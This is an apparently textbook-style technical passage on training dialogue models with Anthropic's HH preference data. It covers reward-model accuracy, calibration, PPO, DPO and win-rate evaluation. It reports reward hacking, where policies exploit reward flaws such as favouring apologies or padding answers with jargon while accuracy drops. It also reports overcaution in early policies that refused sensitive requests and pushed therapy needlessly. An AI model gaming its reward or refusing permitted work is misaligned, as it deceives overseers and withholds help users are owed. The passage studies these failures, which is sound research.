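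Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the pairs. Its labels matched the human labels on 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after HH training, but on only 34 percent of those the reward model got wrong both times. Random flips in the human labels would produce a similar contrast, because both models would disagree with a flipped label, so the gap is not strong evidence of patterned errors. Their finding that mismatches often come from ambiguous pairs is better evidence, since random flips would affect clear pairs just as often.

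### Raw labels and the cleaned set

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried to remove the problem at its source. They asked GPT-4 four times which reply in each HH pair was better, and kept the pair if at least three answers agreed, whether or not GPT-4 sided with the original label. They threw out the pairs that split two against two, along with identical replies, empty replies and pairs whose chosen reply was toxic. The result is CHH-RLHF, a cleaned version of both the training and the test data. Here are four of the ten reward models they tested on it:

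| Reward model | Helpful, base | Helpful, online | Harmless, base | Mixed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 66.1% | 58.5% | 45.3% | 66.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 71.4% | 64.2% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Starling-34B | 80.5% | 74.0% | 77.3% | 80.2% |
| Beaver-7B | 25.4% | 65.7% | 61.8% | 46.3% |

The best model here reaches 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 73 to 75 percent for the best recent models on raw labels. The models and their training data differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of cleaning. Cleaner test labels could produce a rise of that size without any improvement in the model. If cleaning cut the share of wrong labels from 25 to 10 percent, the measured accuracy of a model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would rise from 70 to 82 percent.

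Cleaning also changes which judgments count as correct. GPT-4 decides every label in the new set, so a reward model trained on AI-generated preferences has an advantage, and a reward model is marked wrong when it agrees with people and GPT-4 doesn't. Because the two-against-two pairs are gone, the cleaned set is also a poor test of close calls. A team that uses CHH-RLHF should score the same model on the raw pairs too and report both figures.

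Even after cleaning, three of these four models remain several points less accurate on the online pairs than on the base pairs, so noisy labels alone don't explain why accuracy falls as replies improve.

Beaver-7B's accuracy on the base helpful pairs was 25.4 percent. Random guessing would get about 50 percent, so the model must be ranking these pairs by something negatively correlated with helpfulness. Yet it scored 87.4 percent on the chat part of RewardBench, so a good result on a general test evidently doesn't show that a reward model suits this data.

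### Calibration

Two reward models can have the same accuracy and very different score gaps. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged but can raise a predicted preference probability from 73 percent to nearly 100 percent. A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted preferences occur.

A calibration plot groups the test pairs by the size of their score gap, $\Delta$. For each group, it shows how often the higher-scored reply was the chosen one, plotted against the average gap. The curve $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, drawn on the same axes, shows the share expected from a calibrated model. If a group of 400 pairs has gaps close to 1, a calibrated model would match about 292 of the labels, or 73 percent. A model that matches 320, or 80 percent, is under-confident and its point lies above the curve, while one that matches 260, or 65 percent,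 is over-confident. The margin of error with 400 pairs is about four percentage points, which is why Bai and colleagues set aside 35 percent of their data for this test instead of the 5 percent in their standard split.

They found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while models trained on both helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident. Tanwar and Atanasova likewise saw scores cluster closer to zero after mixed training, even on pairs the model still ranked correctly. Smaller gaps between scores aren't necessarily a fault, since a less accurate model should be less confident.

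Dividing all the scores by one constant, fitted on held-out pairs, reduces a uniform bias of this kind without changing any ranking. The correction matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the score as well as its sign.

Calibration here means agreement with the crowdworkers' labels, so it can't reveal errors that the workers shared. Noise in the labels also limits the gap between the two scores in a pair. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, a calibrated model would never produce a gap above $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, even for a pair with an obvious answer.

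A reward model that is well calibrated on average can still make confident mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it got 86 percent right. In the worst failure, someone asks how a US presidential election works. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly favoured the fluent one. People wrote both replies, but language models wrote all the replies in the training data, and good calibration on text from language models doesn't guarantee good calibration on text written by people.

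### Training on one part and testing on the other

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all harmless data to all helpful data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, because they had learned a preference that the other data reverses. The reply that does what the person asked tends to be chosen in the helpful data and rejected in the harmless data.

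Mixed training largely solved this for large models. Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may first identify the kind of request and then score the reply accordingly. When they gave harmlessness ten times its usual weight in the loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 points in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model.

Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar opposition in 2026, this time on outside benchmarks. They trained 54 models, one for each combination of six architectures of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three kinds of training data, and three random seeds. The table gives average accuracies.

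| Test | Helpful data only | Harmless data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Answering safe requests that sound alarming | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 87.4% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| Similar prompts (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

A reward model trained only on helpfulness data almost never scores the refusal higher, while one trained only on harmlessness data nearly always does, even when the request is safe. Models trained on both kinds of data fall in between on both tests. To explain this, Tanwar and Atanasova examined the models' neurons and found that about half of those most active for one objective were also among the most active for the other. Switching off these shared neurons lowered the mixed models' scores by 10 points on the harmlessness tests and 4.4 on the helpfulness tests.

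Their mixed models may do poorly mainly because they are small. For the SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters, accuracy on the HH validation pairs was about six points lower after mixed training than after training on either part alone. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the difference was about one point. This agrees with the 2022 result and gives little reason to expect the same problem in a reward model of 8 billion parameters or more.

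Le and colleagues (May 2026) measured a milder shift, between data sets that are all about helpfulness or all about harmlessness. Their 8-billion-parameter models scored 58 to 65 percent on Anthropic's helpful pairs after training on HelpSteer3 or UltraFeedback, two other helpfulness data sets, compared with 71 to 73 percent after training on Anthropic's own. In the other direction, models trained on Anthropic's helpful pairs scored 65 to 68 percent on HelpSteer3 and 71 to 75 percent on UltraFeedback.

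All of these figures are above chance, so the data sets agree more than they disagree. They differ in several ways, including their labelling rules and the length of their replies. The average chosen reply is 56 tokens long in Anthropic's helpful data and 389 in HelpSteer3. Noise in Anthropic's labels also lowers the measured accuracy of any model tested on them. If a quarter of the labels were flipped, a measured accuracy of 61 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of 72 percent, and the failure to transfer would be much smaller than it appears.

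### Changing the instruction and keeping the reply

Ordinary reward accuracy is measured on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so a model can score quite well by favouring good writing, whether or not the reply fits the question. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built a test for this from pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, the reply "Random Access Memory" should score higher for a prompt asking what RAM stands for than for one asking what ROM stands for.

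Reward models based on LLaMA-7B scored 49.4 percent on this test, no better than guessing, while people scored 81.7 percent. The models were trained on data for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase, not the HH data. The result is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all the scores for one prompt, so scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

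Their second test avoids this objection by holding the prompt fixed and comparing that prompt's own reply with the reply to the similar prompt. The models still scored only 53.6 percent, against 82.8 percent for people. That is a real weakness, though the human figures rest on 100 examples that three of the paper's authors judged.

The last row of the table above is the nearest evidence for the HH data. LLMBar Neighbor uses similar prompts to build pairs in which the worse reply can look helpful. Helpful-only models were 23.5 percent accurate on it, so they usually gave the worse reply the higher score. Harmless-only models were 74.3 percent accurate, which Tanwar and Atanasova take as a sign of greater robustness. But the same models were only 17.8 percent accurate on easy, ordinary instructions, which suggests that they mark down helpful-looking replies in general and happen to be right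 when the worse reply is the one that looks helpful.

A version of this test is easy to build for the HH data. For each prompt in the helpful test set, the tester finds a similar prompt and has the reward model score both prompts' chosen replies as answers to the first prompt. A reader then removes the cases where either reply would do. In the remaining cases, the first prompt's own reply should score higher nearly every time. Wrong preference labels hardly affect this test, because the right answer doesn't depend on which of two replies a worker picked.

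## Training the dialogue policy on the learned reward

Ranking two existing replies is easier for a reward model than guiding a policy. During training, the policy keeps writing replies that no crowdworker compared, and it moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including replies it overrates. Much of the work at this stage is deciding how far to optimise the policy against the reward model.

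### Reward minus a penalty for drift

The usual objective is the expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the starting policy. For any single prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

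$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is found by multiplying each of the starting policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then dividing by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to 1. Solving this formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

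Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to write either of the two basil replies, which have rewards of 2.3 and 1.3. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the higher-reward reply 73 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of that reply are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

Bai and colleagues used a $\beta$ of only 0.001. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty stayed below 0.1, and a reward gap of 0.1 moves a predicted preference only from 50 to 52.5 percent. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary. With $\beta$ this small, the optimal policy would favor one response over another by 22,000 to 1 if its reward were just 0.01 higher. Their policies must therefore have stayed near the starting point mainly because of small steps and limited training.

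### One PPO update

No one can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. PPO approaches $\pi^*$ through many small updates. Each update works as follows.

1. The policy writes one reply to each prompt in a batch. Anthropic used 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and another 369,000 that a large language model wrote after reading about ten good human examples. Training was about equally efficient on both kinds.
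2. The reward model scores each finished reply.
3. The trainer subtracts the penalty, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$, from each score. If the useful basil reply scores 2.3 and its log ratio is 12, then with Anthropic's $\beta$ the penalty is 0.012 and the total is 2.288.
4. The trainer estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the reply did than expected. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the total for each prompt. If it predicted 1.8, the advantage is 0.488. This subtraction also removes most of the arbitrary offset in reward between one prompt and another.
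5. The policy takes a clipped step. It raises the probability of the tokens (word pieces) in replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in replies with a negative one, within a limit.
6. The trainer may reuse the batch for a few more steps. Then the updated policy writes new replies and the cycle starts again.

The limit in step 5 comes from the quantity that PPO maximises for each token:

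$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

$A$ is the advantage and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. With Anthropic's $\epsilon$ of 0.2, if a token had a probability of 0.30, the objective stops increasing once that probability rises past 0.36 when the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.24 when it is negative. Clipping limits each update but not the total change over a run, so ten updates that each raise a probability by a fifth multiply it by about six.

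Anthropic made one pass over each batch in its main runs, two in its robustness tests and four for its final models. It found that more passes usually made training more stable. The policies generated only the last reply in each conversation, and the earlier turns came from the data. In most runs, replies were limited to 128 tokens.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating this procedure as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss. The replies the policy learns from change as the policy changes, and the reward model may not have been trained on anything like them.

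### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N pursues the same goal without training the policy at all. For each prompt, the starting policy writes N replies, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. The standard formula for the resulting divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives 1.8 for N = 16, 3.9 for N = 128 and only 10 for N = 60,000. The method stays close to the starting policy however many replies it draws.

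In Bai and colleagues' tests, crowdworkers' preference for best-of-N replies grew as N rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. In a very rough comparison, the final PPO models did about as well as best-of-64 or better. Rafailov and colleagues found that gains from best-of-N on the HH data levelled off at about 128 replies. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO because they couldn't get a public PPO model trained on the HH data to beat a model without that training. Their comparison on this data therefore doesn't show how DPO compares with well-run PPO.

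Best-of-N requires generating N replies for every answer the model gives. It is also limited to replies that the starting policy writes reasonably often. If an excellent reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 128 will contain it about 1 percent of the time. PPO can make such a reply common if the policy samples it often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

### Deriving DPO from the same objective

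DPO starts from the exact solution above. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The obstacle is still $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{601}$ possible sequences of 128 tokens. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. The two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms are identical, so they cancel:

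$$r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the reward model's loss and replaced the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

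The policy now also serves as a reward model, and the reward it implies for a reply is $\beta$ times the reply's log ratio. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, their usual setting, and training has raised the log probability of the chosen basil reply by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6. The implied reward gap is then $0.1 \times (4 + 6) = 1$. The predicted preference for the chosen reply is 73 percent and the loss is 0.31, the same as for a separate reward model with a gap of 1.

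Training this way also needs no second network to predict the totals and no sampling.

### What training on fixed pairs leaves out

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the chosen reply's log probability falls by 2 and the rejected reply's falls by 12, the loss is the same 0.31, although both replies have become less likely. The lost probability has gone to other replies, which may be worse than either. Unlike PPO, which would sample some of these replies and score them, DPO trains only on the replies in the dataset.

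The DPO derivation works best when the pairs come from the starting policy. The HH replies come from Anthropic's own models, so one reason to fine-tune on the chosen replies first is to bring the starting policy closer to the text in the pairs. DPO also can't use a prompt without a pair of labelled replies, so it could not have used Anthropic's 369,000 generated prompts.

Training on fixed conversations is a problem for both PPO and DPO. In a real conversation, the policy has to build on its own earlier replies, but in training the earlier turns all come from other models. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the current policy hold whole conversations with a simulated user and continue each one in two different ways from the same point. The update then fits the change in the policy's log ratios to the difference in final reward. An 8-billion-parameter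 Llama 3 model trained this way beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in long conversations. The simulated user was also a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the result may not carry over to conversations with people.

The choice of method may matter less in practice than these differences suggest. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, PPO, best-of-N and DPO policies from the same starting model had win rates within six percentage points of each other.

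### Scoring the policy with a second reward model

Over-optimisation begins when the learned reward keeps rising but true quality stalls or falls. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies, and the policy exploited this.

The most direct way to test whether the policy is improving is to have people compare snapshots from different points in training, but that is slow and expensive. As a cheaper test, Bai and colleagues divided their base and rejection-sampling comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score it. The two models' scores were close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher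 scores than the other one.

The gap means that part of the reward came from quirks of one half of the data. It doesn't show that the replies got worse, since the second score can still be rising, only more slowly. Both reward models can also learn mistakes that most workers shared, such as preferring replies with dead links. Their scores would then agree even as the policy made up more of these links, so the test can reveal over-optimisation but can't rule it out. The 150,000-sample figure comes from a single setup, with replies of at most 32 tokens.

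Anthropic ran the test with seven policy sizes and seven reward model sizes. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

### Reward, distance and what people preferred

In all these runs, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. If the reward is up by 1 point at a divergence of 4, it will be up by about 2 points at 16 and 3 points at 36. Bai and colleagues explain that, near the starting policy, a small change of size $\delta$ in the policy changes the reward in proportion to $\delta$ and the divergence in proportion to $\delta^2$. The increase in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

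The relation helps predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. But the reward here is the learned one, so a straight line on this plot is not evidence that the replies are still improving.

Anthropic eventually had crowdworkers choose between policy snapshots and converted their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A lead of 174 points corresponds to one point of reward and a 73 percent preference. The policies improved a lot, but far less than the reward model predicted.

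Bai and colleagues found that part of the gap arose because the predictions came from single replies at the end of existing dialogues, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the policies from the beginning. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, its predictions fell and much of the gap closed. Using only its rankings and ignoring the size of its scores made little further difference. The rest of the gap came from disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about which replies were better.

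### How over-optimisation grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, traced the whole curve by replacing people with a model. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured true quality with the gold one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for fitted constants, which differ between the two methods, the gold score followed

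$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, the best-of-N score peaks at 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25 and returns to zero at a divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

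Their other findings bear directly on how to run PPO:

- More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing.
- A larger policy started out better and gained less, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.
- The KL penalty worked like early stopping. The gold score depended on the divergence the policy had reached, whatever the penalty, though this may depend on the training settings.
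- Reinforcement learning used up far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method says little about the other.

The gold model's labels had no noise, and the smaller models had the same architecture as the gold one. Real crowdworkers are probably harder to imitate, so over-optimisation may start earlier with human labels.

In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) also found that PPO on the HH data made the learned reward climb steeply while the gold reward began to fall partway through training. They used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter learned one.

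DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the quality of DPO and similar methods by GPT-4 win rates against human-written answers. The reinforcement learning formula above fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for reply length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

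### Why some errors do more damage

Random noise in the reward doesn't produce this decline. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality. Gao and colleagues show that true quality then rises by half as much as the reward and never falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise points out that quality doesn't always rise and then fall under an imperfect reward. It can also improve steadily or decline from the start, depending on the conditions.

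Errors in the reward do the most damage when they affect the replies that training favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses a reward that ranks most replies correctly but reverses the order of the very best ones. With this reward, the win rate looks acceptable at a small divergence but collapses as the divergence grows. If the reward instead ranks only the top 10 percent correctly and misjudges the rest, the win rate soon approaches the best possible. Average accuracy on the HH test pairs is a poor measure of how well a reward ranks the best replies, because few of those pairs contain two excellent replies.

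The newest scaling law explains why more data of the same kind helps so slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as choosing among replies whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$, the gain in quality can't exceed

$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

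where $p$ is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain stops growing once $K$ passes the logarithm. For the 160,800 HH training pairs, the logarithm is at most 12.7, which is its value when every reply suits every prompt. Halving the data lowers this to 12.0 and the maximum gain by less than 3 percent. The law fitted their experiments very well, but these used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and did not include PPO. Since PPO uses up divergence less efficiently, 12.7 isn't a sensible stopping point for a PPO run.

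### Too much harmlessness, too little helpfulness

Anthropic's early policies over-optimised for harmlessness. They gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure.

Bai and colleagues plotted the policy's scores separately for red-teaming and helpfulness prompts. Its harmlessness scores were already at the upper end of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range, with room to improve. They think this is because refusing is easy to learn. To score well on a red-teaming prompt, the policy only has to recognise that the request is harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes a different answer every time.

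More red-teaming data of the same kind would not have helped, because it contains so few thoughtful responses to harmful requests.

Bai and colleagues say they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also checked how often the final policy gave the better reply in a test pair a higher probability than the worse one. This rate did not seem to improve on the harmlessness pairs, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was responsible.

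The average reward across helpfulness and red-teaming prompts can rise without any improvement in helpfulness. If 40 percent of the prompts are red-teaming prompts and the reward on those rises by 2 points, the average rises by 0.8 even if the reward on helpfulness prompts hasn't changed.

### Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy

A reward model is least reliable on replies better than those it was trained on, and a successful policy writes such replies. Anthropic addressed this with *iterated online training*. It trained the best policy it could, had crowdworkers compare that policy's replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the cycle. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so Anthropic gave the workers replies from several snapshots of the policy at once.

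Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but these policies also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison on helpfulness alone. They trained one policy with a reward model trained on about 44,000 base comparisons, and another with a reward model trained on the same number split evenly between the base, rejection-sampling and online tranches. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data.

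This is good evidence that comparisons between better replies are more useful than the same number of comparisons between ordinary ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data generated by the trained policy, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. Anthropic also thought its workers had probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more accurate.

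The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

The online tranche of the public data contains only replies from Anthropic's policies. A team that trains a different model will get different replies and mistakes, so it needs at least a few thousand comparisons of its own.

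### Curves to log and when to stop

The learned reward nearly always goes up, so it can't show when to stop. These curves are more useful together:

| Curve | Sign that training should stop |
|---|---|
| Learned reward, separately for helpful and harmless prompts | One passes the top of the range in the comparison data while the other stays flat |
| Score from a second reward model, trained on the other half of the data | It levels off or falls while the learned reward rises |
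| KL divergence and its square root | The divergence grows quickly with little gain in reward |
| People's choices between snapshots | A later snapshot loses to an earlier one, or wins much less often than the reward gap predicts |
| Reply length, and the share of replies with apologies, refusals or stock phrases | They climb on prompts that don't call for them |
| Uncertainty of the reward | It rises along with the reward |

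Zhang and colleagues offer a cheap way to compute the last of these. They take the reward model's internal summary of a reply, a vector $e$ from its final layer, and calculate

$$U = b\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}$$

where $b$ is a constant and the matrix $M$ combines the vectors of all the replies in the training pairs. $U$ is small for replies like those in the pairs and large for unfamiliar ones. In their HH runs, it rose as the learned and gold rewards moved apart. Penalising uncertain rewards during PPO is also possible, and a policy trained with their version of this won 31 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO on the HH data, lost 20 percent and tied the rest.

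Limiting KL divergence does not by itself prevent a model's reward from rising while its answers become less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model learning to answer legal questions with checkable answers. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent, and the logged divergence never reached 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

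Dialogue has no answer key, so people have to judge the responses. A practical routine is to save a snapshot of the policy at regular intervals, have people compare each one with the starting policy on about 200 prompts, and keep the snapshot they prefer most often, even if it is an early one. The final win rate has to be measured on different prompts, because the chosen snapshot may have scored well partly by luck. If ten snapshots were all exactly as good as the starting policy, the top scorer would still be expected to win about 55 percent of its 200 comparisons.

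## Comparing the policy with held-out responses and computing the win rate

Measuring a win rate requires a set of test prompts, a comparison reply for each prompt, and sampling settings for the policy. A team should fix all three in advance, because each can move the result by several points and people who try several versions tend to report the best one.

### The DPO dialogue experiment

Several later papers follow the dialogue experiment in which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO. It went as follows.

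1. They took Pythia-2.8B, a public model with 2.8 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned it on the chosen replies. The result was the starting policy.
2. They trained the starting policy with DPO on the HH pairs, in batches of 64 with $\beta = 0.1$.
3. They took the test prompts that consist of a single message and sampled replies at several temperatures.
4. GPT-4 saw the message, the policy's reply and the chosen reply from the test split, with the two replies in random order. Its instructions asked which reply was more helpful and required a one-sentence comparison followed by a single letter, so it couldn't declare a tie.

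*Direct Preference Optimization* tested four alternatives in the same way: the starting policy, the original Pythia-2.8B with two sample dialogues in its prompt, best-of-128 sampling, and a public PPO model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that won more than half its comparisons, and it matched or beat best-of-128. Its win rate peaked early in training and then stayed fairly steady, with a slight decline that the researchers thought might be over-optimisation.

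Oddly, the public PPO model did not beat the original Pythia-2.8B, even though the PPO model's name suggests it has about 6 billion parameters, twice as many as the other models. The model or the way it was prompted was probably faulty.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. The instructions to GPT-4 mention only helpfulness, although about a quarter of the HH test pairs come from red teaming. A policy that explains how to break into a car could therefore beat a chosen reply that declines to. The comparison between methods also used each method's best temperature, which favours lucky results.

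### Which test prompts to use

An HH conversation yields about four comparisons, so only roughly 2,100 of the 8,552 test pairs have a single-message prompt. These pairs are quick to judge, and no two come from the same conversation. But they leave out follow-up questions, corrections and requests that depend on something said earlier.

"Single-turn" can also mean that the policy writes one reply, however long the conversation before it. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* calls its HH task single-turn, although its judge's input includes a conversation history before the final message.

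Earlier assistant turns in these longer prompts come from Anthropic's 2022 models, so testing how a policy handles a conversation of its own requires a separate source of user messages. Gao and colleagues took the user's messages from 500 HH test dialogues, had each policy answer them in order, and used GPT-4 to compare the complete dialogues. However, the later user messages respond to replies the policy never gave. For example, a user might thank the assistant for a recipe when the policy had only asked about allergies.

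A simulated user, like the one they trained with, avoids this. In their tests with one on another data set, the ranking changed with the length of the conversation. All the policies faced the same opponent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Policy | Win rate at the first turn | Win rate at the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 70.4% | 55.4% |
| Their own 8-billion-parameter policy | 55.2% | 58.6% |

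A test on opening messages alone would have put the larger model 15 points ahead. With 500 conversations, that lead is too large to be due to chance, though the three-point difference at the fifth turn could be.

The overall win rate also depends on the mix of helpful and harmless prompts. A policy that wins 60 percent of comparisons on helpful prompts and 40 percent on harmless ones would have an overall win rate of 54.6 percent with the mix in the HH test split, but 50 percent with equal numbers of each. This is another reason to report the two parts separately.

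### What to compare the replies with

A win rate of 50 percent means something different for each kind of comparison reply.

| Comparison reply | Meaning of a 50 percent win rate |
|---|---|
| Held-out chosen reply | The policy does about as well as the better of two replies from 2022 |
| Starting policy | Training brought no net improvement that the judge could detect |
| Policy trained with a rival method | Neither method is better on these prompts |
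| Reply by a human writer | The judge likes the policy's replies as often as the writer's |

**The held-out chosen reply** is the most common choice for models trained from scratch on the HH data. It stays the same from one paper to the next, and it costs nothing. To see how high a bar it sets, suppose that the model behind a pair now writes a third reply to the same prompt. If the worker picked the better of the first two, the third reply beats the chosen one a third of the time, because each of the three is equally likely to be the best. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, this rises to

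$$0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.25 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.42$$

A policy exactly as good as Anthropic's 2022 models would win between 33 and 42 percent of the time with an accurate judge, and a policy that imitated the chosen replies perfectly would win 50 percent. A small model that has only been trained to imitate those replies should win a little less than 50 percent.

Recent models can easily beat the held-out chosen responses. The Llama 3 model that Nguyen and colleagues tested won about nine times in ten after supervised fine-tuning alone, which leaves little room for preference training to raise the win rate. Many chosen responses in the harmless part of the data are nonsense or harmful, so a policy can beat them without giving a safe answer.

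**The starting policy** is a better opponent for measuring what preference training added, but Afzali and colleagues point out that a better starting policy is harder to beat. When they trained OPT models, an older public family, with DPO on human labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter model beat its starting policy 71.5 percent of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model did so only 56.9 percent of the time.

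The opponent can differ even between two methods in one paper. Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned some of their starting policies on replies that people preferred and others on replies that a small model labelled as better. If they compared each policy with its own starting policy, as their definition of the metric suggests, they measured the win rates for human and machine labels against different opponents. A difference of two or three points between those win rates could reflect a weaker opponent.

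**A rival method** is the right comparison when researchers claim that one method beats another. The result then depends on how well they trained the rival.

Hiring human writers for the comparison is expensive, and few papers on the HH data do it. Bai and colleagues paid freelance writers with professional experience to write good assistant replies, and crowdworkers preferred the replies of Anthropic's online-trained policy 57 percent of the time. The policy had an advantage, because Anthropic had trained it on crowdworkers' choices, while the writers had only seen some examples. The result therefore shows that the policy suited these judges slightly better than the writers did, but doesn't establish that its replies were better or more accurate.

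### Temperature and length limit

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 69 and 31 percent. At temperature 0, the policy always picks the most likely token.

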